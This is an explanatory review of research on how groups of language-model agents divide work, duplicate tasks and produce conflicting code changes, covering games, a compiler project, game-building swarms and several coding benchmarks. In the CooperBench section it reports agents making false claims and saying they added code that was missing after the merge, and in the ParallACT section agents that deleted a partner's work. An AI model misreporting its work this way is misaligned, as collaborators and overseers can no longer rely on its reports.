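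El Kandoussi also ran each agent alone and found that the marked behaviors fell from 64% of messages to 4%, which he takes as proof that the group produces them. Part of this drop was inevitable, since an agent by itself has nobody to agree with or lead. The study also covers only talk, and an agent that often takes the lead in a chat may not do different work from the others.

Most of these groups included one broken agent that returned only error messages, so El Kandoussi could look for the kind of reserve that the threshold model predicts. The other agents responded to the failure in 6 of the 21 runs in the main series. They mostly remarked on it, and took over or reassigned the broken agent's work only five times in total.

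Long-running agents outside games also seem to take up different roles. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents running continuously on the chat platform Discord and found that they came to hold different positions in the message network. One agent received the most messages, another contacted the others most, and a third stayed at the edge of the network. However, in almost any set of conversations among six agents, one will receive the most messages. Showing that these positions are roles rather than accidents would take repeated runs, or at least evidence that the same agent held its position for a long time.

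### Agents that learn together

In all the societies above, the models stayed fixed and only their prompts changed. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, the 2026 study with the Overcooked results discussed earlier, trained the models themselves on their experience. Seven agents played Cleanup, a game with a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow back only while the dirt stays below a certain level. Eating apples earns points and cleaning earns none, but the apples run out if no one cleans.

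All seven agents started from the same small language model. Each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change, and all were trained on the team's total score. Nobody told them who should clean. By the end of training, three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and the seventh, which the researchers call a helper, barely moved. The team collected about 93 apples per game, compared with none before training.

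When the seven agents shared one adapter, they collected an average of 0.1 apples. Training updates from cleaning and eating changed the same weights and canceled each other out, so the agents would all clean or all eat for a while and then revert. With separate adapters, a small chance event early in training could grow into a lasting habit, much as it did for the five simulated insect workers.

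Separate adapters were not enough to make the agents specialize, however. In another version, the agents had them but wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a short menu. All seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from game to game. The researchers checked the split into cleaners and eaters in only one training run, so it isn't clear how often it would recur or whether other runs would also produce three of each.

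The cleaners' work benefits the team only through apples that other agents eat, so this split is hard to explain as seven agents working independently. By contrast, in the Overcooked kitchen where each cook could reach everything, one agent spent 69% of its choices on loading onions and handled all the later steps, while the other waited 72% of the time. A measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence would probably rate the two as highly specialized because they behaved so differently.

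But each agent could deliver meals when the researchers ran it alone, so the one that usually waited could do the whole job. The agents had also never passed each other an item. One agent was doing the work while the other mostly idled, rather than the two acting as cook and assistant.

Waiting can also help the group. In a third game, Commons Harvest, seven agents picked apples from six patches, and a patch died for good once it was empty. After training, about two agents harvested while the others waited. Between two and three patches survived to the end of the game, whereas the untrained agents had destroyed all six by the halfway point. Someone who saw only an agent's actions could not tell these waiting agents from the idle cook.

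### Riedl's test for coordination

Running agents alone works when a single agent could in principle do the task. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a test for a game that makes no sense with one player. Ten agents each guess a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

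Groups do badly at this game when every agent behaves the same way. Suppose the target is 43 and all ten agents guess 5, for a total of 50. If they all go down by one, the total is 40, and if they then all go up by one, it is 50 again. To get from 40 to 43, three agents have to go up by one while the other seven stay at 4. Groups of people can learn to do this by settling into different roles, with some reacting to the feedback and others keeping the same guess.

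Riedl's test looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. As a simple case, imagine that two people each toss a coin, and the outcome of interest is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin tells an observer nothing about the outcome, but seeing both settles it. For the guessing game, one version of the test computes

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

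Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess lies from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when each is considered separately and the results are added up. A negative S doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts information that several agents share more than once.

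Such measures can be positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with the same measures computed on shuffled records. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, to test whether the agents' identities mattered. The other shifted the agents' records in time relative to each other, which preserved each agent's own pattern but removed any sign of agents adjusting to one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a job, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

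Data pooled across many groups showed signs of synergy under all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. Lasting differences between agents depended on the prompt. With the plain prompt, the agents differed only through random variation and temporary drift. Personas gave them steadier habits, and the instruction to think about others sharpened the differences further. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when the prompt included that instruction.

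As in Project Sid, identical agents in Riedl's experiment did not develop stable roles until something made them take the others into account. Nobody told any agent which role to take, but the experimenter's prompt led them to consider the others, so the experiment is a borderline case of agents specializing on their own.

The prompts made no significant difference to how often the groups found the target. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This fits the idea that agents need to differ while pursuing the same goal. An analysis of whether the third prompt improved results by raising synergy was inconclusive (p = 0.053).

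Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three did about as well as GPT-4.1, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning when they thought about the other agents, as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with feedback that depended on everyone else's guesses.

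## Why do agents working in parallel do the same work twice?

When agents haven't settled into different roles, some of them usually pick the same task and duplicate work. They can still divide the job well if each happens to pick a different task. The amount of duplicated work depends on how many agents and tasks there are, and on how evenly the agents' choices spread across the tasks.

### Coverage when agents choose independently

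Suppose n agents each choose one task at the same moment, without knowing what the others will choose. An agent picks task i with probability pᵢ and passes it over with probability 1 − pᵢ. All n agents pass it over with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so at least one takes it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the tasks gives the expected number of different tasks the group covers:

E = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

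With 16 agents and 16 equally likely tasks, every pᵢ is 1/16. Each task then has a 64% chance that someone takes it, and the group covers about 10.3 tasks. Nearly six agents' worth of work is duplicated, although no task is more attractive than any other. If the agents have a favorite task, coverage drops further:

| How 16 agents choose among 16 tasks | Different tasks covered | Chance that two given agents pick the same task |
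|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally likely | 10.3 | 6% |
| One task draws 60% of choices, the rest share 40% | 6.3 | 37% |
| One task draws 80% of choices, the rest share 20% | 3.9 | 64% |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σpᵢ². Adding agents is an inefficient way to offset a shared preference for one task. When one task draws 60% of choices, it takes about 36 agents to cover the 10.3 tasks that 16 agents cover on average when every task is equally likely to be chosen.

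The formula also assumes that the agents choose independently, so it overestimates coverage if something steers them all the same way. For example, if every agent picks its task from the last digits of the day's date, all 16 agents do the same task on any given day. Over many days each task might still come up equally often, which would suggest a coverage of 10.3.

Repeating a task is sometimes useful. As described earlier, a majority vote among five separate answers to a question was right more often than a single answer. But a bug needs only one fix, so a second agent that writes the same fix adds little or nothing.

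### Why copies of one model make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make the same first move because little sets them apart. According to Anthropic's researchers, agents differ only in their model, their harness and their context, meaning the text they work from. Models also pick their words with some randomness, but often not enough to send the agents to different tasks.

In an early version of the game-building experiment, for example, 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop". "Mvp" stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version that works, and a game loop is the code that keeps a game running, so most of the 18 were probably about to write the same part of the game. Their share, 60%, happens to match the second row of the table.

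In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents had to work together and each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could communicate but overlapped anyway, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 16 language models and 301 people, using 12 open questions such as "name a city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and the rest had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

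| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Same answer as the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Different answer from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The case in the bottom row is the closest to dividing work. Copies of a model did respond to the goal, and their agreement fell from 58% to 27%, but they still made the same choice far more often than people did. As an illustration, if 16 agents choose among 16 tasks and one favorite draws half of all choices, the agreement rate is also about 27%, and the agents would cover about 7.3 tasks on average.

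The models knew plenty of answers, and most could list many valid ones on request. Their written reasoning usually contained the right idea, which was to name something obscure. A likely problem is that two copies following the same reasoning can arrive at the same obscure city. When Ballestero and colleagues had the models write a long list and pick from it at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. So the copies were able to give different answers more often than they did when left to find their own method.

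Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, helped only slightly. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made no significant difference on average, though it helped the models that don't reason before answering. When copies of the same model were supposed to differ, they agreed 11% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 93% of the time for Gemma 3 27B. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models did better, so current models may collide less.

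Outside such games, the evidence that models give similar answers is less settled. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that individual models repeat themselves heavily and that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, since even answers with different ideas often share wording and style. Still, when 15 models in their study wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, and the rest were spread over many less common images. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. This suggests that agents choosing tasks can pick less obvious options, but that few will do so without some prompting.

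### Something to break the tie

If two agents choose between two tasks and each picks the first with probability p, they end up on different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. To do better without communicating, the agents need some difference between them that they can both use.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents in one-round games without messages. Each agent knew that the other ran on the same model. In games that reward the two agents for choosing differently, several small models did nearly as badly as possible because both copies kept choosing the same option. GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the best joint result and 0 is a standard benchmark for players who can't coordinate. That score is hard to explain if the agents had nothing to break the tie, as Sinishaw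 and colleagues say. But they ran the agents as "Player 1" and "Player 2", and those labels would be enough to break the tie if the agents could see them.

Such labels can strongly affect what agents choose, as an experiment in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows. Four agents each decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of them took part. Each prompt contained a long random identifier unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly treated the identifier as a random number and took part if its value fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

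This worked well when each agent had its own identifier. When all four agents shared one identifier, they all made the same choice in about 90% of groups, compared with about 20% expected if they had chosen independently. These groups did worse than if no agent had taken part. The average share of agents taking part hardly changed, so testing one agent at a time would have missed the problem.

Giving agents different identifiers did not always work either. One common type of identifier begins with the time it was created, and those created in the same millisecond all had low values, so nearly every agent took part. When agents shared an identifier, telling them to choose at random and independently of the others reduced agreement, but more than 60% of groups were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number was the most reliable fix. In all 768 answers, the agent took part if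 its number was below one third and stayed out otherwise.

These agents made a yes-or-no choice rather than picking tasks from a list. But agents starting work on the same software project often see the same ticket number and files, so they may have the same problem. Giving each agent a private random number takes almost no effort.

### Duplication among agents that can see each other's work

Agents can repeat each other's work even when they share a workspace and can read what the others have done. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case, in which four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads the data format XML, in a low-level programming language. They ran in CORAL, a system where agents choose their own experiments and share their notes and results.

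Two of the agents started from the same version of the code and chose the same next feature, a check for duplicate attributes. One submitted it, and two minutes later the other submitted a nearly identical version, which included a helper function with the same name. The second agent had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before the first agent had submitted anything.

Both agents then noticed the overlap, wrote it down, and identified the same feature as the next thing to do. This time one of them posted a note claiming it so that others would stay away. The other had last checked the notes before the claim went up, so it built the feature too and finished first. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had each built the same two features, and neither of the second versions raised the group's best score.

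Agents could see from the shared record what others had finished. The record was much less useful for learning what others were about to do, because a claim prevents duplicate work only if the other agents read it before they start. Reading the record can even cause duplication. In another CORAL run, one agent found an old note about a useful feature that the leading version of the program lacked, and put the feature back. A second agent read the same note and did the same, and a third later added the feature again.

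Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when agents choose tasks without seeing each other's work. In their own system, an agent called the Advisor normally gives each of three workers a different experiment. For this test, the Advisor still proposed experiments, but the researchers withheld them from the workers. At one point, all three workers chose to add the same text-decoding feature to the same starting code, where the Advisor had proposed three different tasks. Complete overlaps like this occurred in all three runs.

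Groups without assignments improved the libexpat code less than groups with assignments did from the same starting points, by 84% in one comparison and 53% in another. On a second task, making a short program run faster, they made 11% and 46% less progress. Duplication may not explain the whole gap, because the assignments also told the workers which ideas looked promising. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much each factor contributed.

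In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange messages while choosing among 20 small programming tasks. The study compared teams of up to five agents that chose their own tasks with teams whose tasks were assigned in advance. The median team with assigned tasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median team that chose its own worked 0.88 times as fast. The teams that chose their own tasks also failed a median of 19 tests while working, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks.

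Agents lost some time to duplication, when they edited the same file at once or completely rewrote a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round. In other rounds they made no progress because they blocked each other on the same task or discussed what to do next. One advantage of letting agents choose their own tasks was that faster agents could pick up work that a slow one hadn't reached, so the teams spent less time waiting for their slowest member.

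### The C compiler project

A lock can prevent the kind of late claim that caused trouble for the two CORAL agents, because an agent has to reserve a task before starting it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes a large project that relied on locks and had no manager. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler from scratch. A compiler turns source code into instructions a computer can run, and this one had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

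Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and sent its changes to a central repository. To lock a task, it added a text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If two agents tried to add the same file, the version-control software accepted only the first, and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its work with everyone else's and removed the lock. The harness then started a new session, and the agent chose again. The agents had no other way to send each other messages. Carlini writes that they mostly took whatever problem seemed the most obvious next step, a habit that leads copies of a model to choose the same task.

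For much of the project this did little harm, because the compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests. Each agent could pick a different failing test, and if another agent had already locked that test, it moved on to another. The failing tests also served as a list of unfinished work, which locks alone don't provide. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) found that in a simulation where simple scripted agents had only locks, 64% of completed work repeated tasks that were already finished.

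Carlini's harness also spread the agents out by varying which tests they ran. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Its sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could tell whether it had broken something, but other agents had different samples. Copies of the same model therefore saw different failures. Similarly, the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment did better with different random numbers.

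Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source program, such as the database SQLite. This also went well, but the agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel. The kernel either compiles into a working system or doesn't, so every agent ran into the same bug. Each one fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

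In the formula, the number of available tasks had dropped to one, so the group couldn't cover more than one task however many agents it had. Locks are little help here, since they can only send an agent to another task if there is one. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Parallel subagents*, use the episode to make the point that an instruction such as "fix the compiler" doesn't divide any work. Each agent needs its own failure to work on, or its own part of the program.

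Carlini solved the problem by changing the test. A new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a compiler known to work, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve those remaining files, and the agent could narrow it down by handing more of them back to GCC. Agents could then work in parallel again because they found different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those also required searching through pairs of files.

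The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux for three types of processor. Building the compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The programs the compiler produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with its optimizations turned off.

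The project shows that a group without a manager can build something large if there are always separate tasks in its environment to work on. Carlini reports no comparison with a single agent, so the project doesn't establish whether 16 agents were better than one. He also gave some agents standing jobs, such as writing documentation or making the compiler faster, so the group wasn't entirely without roles. Locks don't always work this smoothly. At the software company Cursor, agents held them too long or forgot to release them.

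Models also often write a new version of a function that already exists elsewhere in the code. Even a single agent can do this if it doesn't know or no longer remembers what the code contains. Carlini therefore assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

The agents also had to repeat much of their reading. Every session started with no memory of the project, so the agent spent considerable time finding its way around, although progress files from earlier sessions helped. *SquidAgent* (2026) calls this the "re-exploration cost" of working in parallel. Each parallel worker has to learn the project's conventions, which a single agent would learn only once. *SquidAgent* therefore runs workers in parallel only if the estimated cost of the slowest worker, plus re-exploration and keeping the parts consistent, is lower than that of doing the tasks in sequence.

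### The game-building experiment

In the C compiler project, Carlini could redesign the tests when the agents got stuck. In Anthropic's game-building experiment of August 2026, swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours and had to find separate tasks for themselves. Each swarm ran on one of five models, and its agents shared a forum as well as the repository.

Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents only to form teams and work together, another specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive and had the others take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, so Anthropic averaged the results over all three.

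The researchers measured the share of pull requests that were merged and how much the agents worked on the same files. They called the second measure code sharing. An agent's score for a file is the share of that file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is an average over its files, weighted by how much of each it wrote. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means that no other agent wrote any of its files, and a score near one means that it mostly makes small additions to files others wrote.

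The five models coordinated in three different ways:

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

The two oldest models wasted the most work. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

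Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of these conflicts by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, so others had little reason to change them. This can be fine, since programmers also try to split software into parts that people can work on separately. But two agents could each write their own inventory system in different files, and both pull requests would merge without a conflict. Anthropic's measures can't detect this, so there may be some duplication even when the merge rate is high, especially since models tend to rewrite functions that already exist.

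Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. This is harder than working on separate files, because agents have to account for code that others are changing. But merging shared code smoothly was not enough to make a good game. Sonnet 5's games were poor too, with confusing interfaces and a pace that human players couldn't follow.

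## Why do agents' changes clash even when they can talk to each other?

Agents that pick different tasks can still make conflicting changes, because two tasks often involve the same code. In experiments with pairs of coding agents, messages have closed only a small part of the performance gap between two agents and one, even though each agent can announce what it is about to change.

### Textual and semantic conflicts

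A textual conflict arises when two agents edit the same lines in different ways. Git, the most common version-control software, compares both edited versions with the version they started from. It keeps a change if only one agent edited the passage, but if both edited it differently, Git reports a conflict and someone has to decide what the passage should contain.

A semantic conflict occurs when each change works alone but the changes fail together, as in the earlier example of a function that returns a list while its caller expects a dictionary. Git reports no conflict, but the program crashes when it runs.

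Some semantic conflicts produce wrong results without causing a crash. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads prices from a database. One agent makes it faster by keeping a copy of every price it has looked up, and changes the existing update function to delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. After the merge, a price that the new function has lowered from 100 to 80 still shows as 100, even though each agent's change was correct for the code it had seen.

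To count semantic conflicts, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined:

Δ = |F(A+B) − (F(A) ∪ F(B))|

Here F(A) is the set of tests that fail with change A alone, F(B) is the set that fail with change B alone, and F(A+B) is the set that fail with both. If A alone fails test 1, B alone fails nothing, and the combination fails tests 1, 4 and 5, then Δ is 2, because tests 4 and 5 fail only in the combination.

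### One requirement for each agent

Mediratta and colleagues built a benchmark, ParallACT, to measure how well agents handle such clashes. Of its 155 tasks, 85 have contradictory requirements, which compete for the same code, and 70 have complementary ones, which depend on a shared interface.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price, relative to one agent on the same kind of task.

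| Arrangement | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents, four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware but without messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
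| Parallel, free-form messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages at checkpoints in a shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, messages at checkpoints in separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, messages plus the other agent's requirement | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Telling the agents about each other raised the number of contradictory tasks they solved from 8 to 13 out of 50, which could well be due to chance. Agents that exchanged checkpoint messages through separate inboxes solved more of these tasks than agents with no contact (p = 0.04), but used nearly twice as many tokens.

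Mediratta and colleagues also ran all 155 tasks with three models whose weights anyone can download, each in two harnesses. Averaged over the six combinations, a single agent solved 60% of the contradictory tasks. Parallel agents without checkpoint messages solved 19%, whether or not they knew about each other, and those with checkpoint messages solved 27%. Messages therefore seem to help a little.

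Taking turns worked much better. The second agent could see the first one's finished code, and the pair used about as many tokens as two parallel agents that were unaware of each other. In the six other combinations, taking turns once did as well as a single agent. A second round of turns made the work much more expensive without improving it. The main drawback is waiting, since the last of 100 agents could start only after the other 99 had finished.

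Agents that took turns also sometimes deleted each other's work. On contradictory tasks, the next agent deleted at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added in 23% of handoffs. Mediratta and colleagues expected access to the edit history to prevent this, but with it, such deletions rose from 15% to 30% of handoffs across both kinds of task. Agents often mistook the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own requirement and replaced them.

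Lack of programming skill doesn't explain the parallel agents' results. In one version of the experiment, each agent could run the tests for its own requirement while it worked. On each side, 98% of the changes passed their own tests, but the combined program met both requirements in only 38% of the contradictory tasks.

In one of those tasks, two agents had to change the function that Ansible, a tool for managing servers, uses to check whether a variable name is valid. One had to tighten the rules, and the other had to add an option that allows names with dots. The first rewrote the body of the function, while the second added its option to the old body. Each change passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict between them. A single agent solved the task, and so did two agents that took turns. Agents working in parallel failed under every arrangement, even when they could exchange messages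 and knew each other's requirements.

The low scores may partly reflect how the researchers merged the changes. They tried three methods and counted a task as solved if any worked. The most advanced method used a very small language model from *CooperBench*, trained to resolve trivial conflicts. Even this model raised the six other combinations' score on contradictory tasks from 9% to 19% when the agents were unaware of each other. A stronger model given both changes would presumably recover more, much as the second agent did when agents took turns.

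### Late reading and agreements that don't hold

When a single Opus 4.8 agent failed, the cause was nearly always wrong code. Parallel agents often failed because their changes clashed. In 58% of their failures on contradictory tasks, each change passed its own tests but no combination worked, and nearly all of these cases involved a textual conflict. On complementary tasks, 53% of failures were semantic conflicts, in which the changes merged but used inconsistent names, function inputs or data formats.

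The agents mostly discussed the piece of code or interface that their requirements had in common. They did so in 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary ones, and they usually sent their first message before they began to edit.

The agents read their messages late. To see new messages, an agent had to run a command, and most agents did so mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. An agent that learns about a shared function only at the end has to redo its work or leave the clash in place.

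Agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 74% on complementary ones. Runs with an agreement succeeded more often, but on contradictory tasks 61% of them still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes agents didn't follow the plan, or each left the merging to the other. In many cases they tried to keep the agreement and failed anyway. Git compares text, so if both agents write the function they agreed on but choose different variable names or quotation marks, their changes still conflict.

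The agents therefore have to agree on both what the shared code should do and who writes it. They did this far more reliably when each knew the other's requirement. In 85% of those conversations on contradictory tasks, they named one agent as the owner of the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% of those without one, although the 29% comes from only about seven runs. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, which costs more than using a single agent from the start. A planner could also name the owner before work starts.

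### Promises that the other agent can't check

*CooperBench* appeared in January 2026, ten months before ParallACT, and tested older models. In each task, two agents each add a feature to an open-source library. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions conflict when merged. Unlike the unaware agents in ParallACT, these agents knew from the start that their changes would be merged, and they were told to coordinate. Each worked on its own copy of the code, and new messages appeared automatically in its next prompt.

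The table gives the number of tasks, out of 652, in which the final code passed the tests for both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

By these counts, the two-agent success rate for the two strongest models is slightly above the rounded 25% in the paper's summary, and the loss is 42–45% of the tasks that one agent could solve.

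Removing the message tool made no significant difference to success. GPT-5 pairs solved about 28% of tasks with or without it. Messages did reduce textual conflicts, because the agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 51% for the rest, though the pairs that planned early may have been better coordinated anyway.

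Agents can avoid editing the same lines and still clash if they don't agree on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and files. One option was supposed to be off by default. The first agent set it correctly, but the second also added that option to its own version and reported it as on by default. Neither agent noticed the mismatch, and the task failed.

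To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. The table compares these causes with what Mediratta and colleagues found.

| Problem | *CooperBench* | ParallACT |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the other agent's work | 42% of failures: an agent hears the other's plan but works as if that code won't exist | Agents read few messages before their first edit |
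| Broken commitments | 32%: promised code is missing or differs from the agreement | Agreements often end in conflicts, even when both agents try to keep them |
| Poor communication | 26%: unanswered questions and missing information | Agents mostly discuss the right topic |

The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Mediratta and colleagues classified failures differently. Still, poor messages seem to have been a bigger problem in *CooperBench*, where agents often repeated themselves or made false claims. This may be because newer models write better messages, but the tasks and instructions also differed.

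In a typical broken commitment, an agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported that it had added both. After the merge, one of them was missing, and the program failed. The other agent had relied on the report because it couldn't see its partner's copy of the code. In another case, an agent warned its partner that their changes would conflict if both added a certain section. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and its incorrect version ended up in the merged program.

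Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected models able to speak English to coordinate closely but found the opposite, and that their fluent messages often hid failures. The researchers propose making agents' promises checkable, for instance by having an agent paste the exact first line of a function into its message. They also recommend training models on tasks that reward coordination.

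*CooperBench* delivered messages automatically, which would seem to avoid the late reading in ParallACT, but the messages still didn't raise success. Neither experiment tried automatic delivery with newer models, so it could still help them.

The conference version of *CooperBench*, from October 2026, adds a comparison with people. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved about three. So two workers can split these tasks and still succeed. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

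A small experiment with 46 tasks found that success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of this drop would happen anyway if each additional agent brings another feature that has to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success, 69% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual results were worse, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

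### What one accurate message can do

Xia and colleagues tested how much a good message could help if it arrived in time. In their benchmark, STALE, a script changes a function's interface while an agent writes code that calls the function. The script might rename the function, add a required input or change the type of result. An agent that doesn't know about the change writes code for the old interface. Git merges the script's change and the agent's code without reporting a conflict, but the program fails.

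In one set of tasks, the script changed up to four small functions that the researchers had added to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When agents weren't told about the change, their code caused an average of 2.5 new test failures after the merge. When they received a message of about 130 tokens describing it, the average fell to 0.04.

The researchers then applied the same kinds of change to 12 existing Django functions. Uninformed GPT-5.5 agents produced semantic conflicts in 105 of 108 runs. With the message, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

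One message helped far more here than whole conversations did in ParallACT, probably because it was complete and correct, described a finished change, and reached the agent before it started. The agent had nothing to negotiate, since the other side was a script whose change was already fixed. Agents that take turns have a similar advantage because the second one works from settled code. Two agents working at the same time can usually share only plans, which may change, and Xia and colleagues didn't test messages about plans.

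### How often changes clash outside these tests

STALE used changes designed to break things and required the agent to use the affected functions, so its 97% failure rate doesn't measure how common semantic conflicts are. ParallACT and CooperBench also selected tasks for their potential to clash.

Xia and colleagues also looked for natural cases. They took 417 pairs of related pull requests from Django's history and had agents redo the two tasks in each pair separately. In 834 runs, only one pair of changes produced a semantic conflict. At first there seemed to be many more, partly because the researchers had tested each change only on its own task but the combination on both, so a failure caused by one change alone looked like a clash.

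This near-absence of conflicts probably understates the problem. Developers had reviewed the original pull requests and may have removed clashes before accepting them. A better estimate would need records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviews or repairs it.

In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) examined 577,045 pairs of pull requests that AI agents had open at the same time. Only 7.4% of the pairs changed any of the same files. The researchers then replayed 5,936 merges between pairs of accepted pull requests that had changed the same source file, and 21% produced a textual conflict.

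Agents can't always prevent textual conflicts by keeping to separate files. In a smaller sample, 79 of 167 conflicts involved pull requests whose own changes shared no files. This probably happened because the pull requests started from different versions of the code, so merging them also meant reconciling older differences between those versions.

Clashes also occur on ordinary programming tasks where one agent hands out the work. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,062 runs in which a main agent could create helpers as needed. Of the 804 coordination failures they identified, 213 involved agents writing to the same or related files at the same time. In another 54, agents disturbed a shared environment. For example, two helpers kept deleting and recreating the same temporary folder, and one of them unknowingly continued with the other's files.

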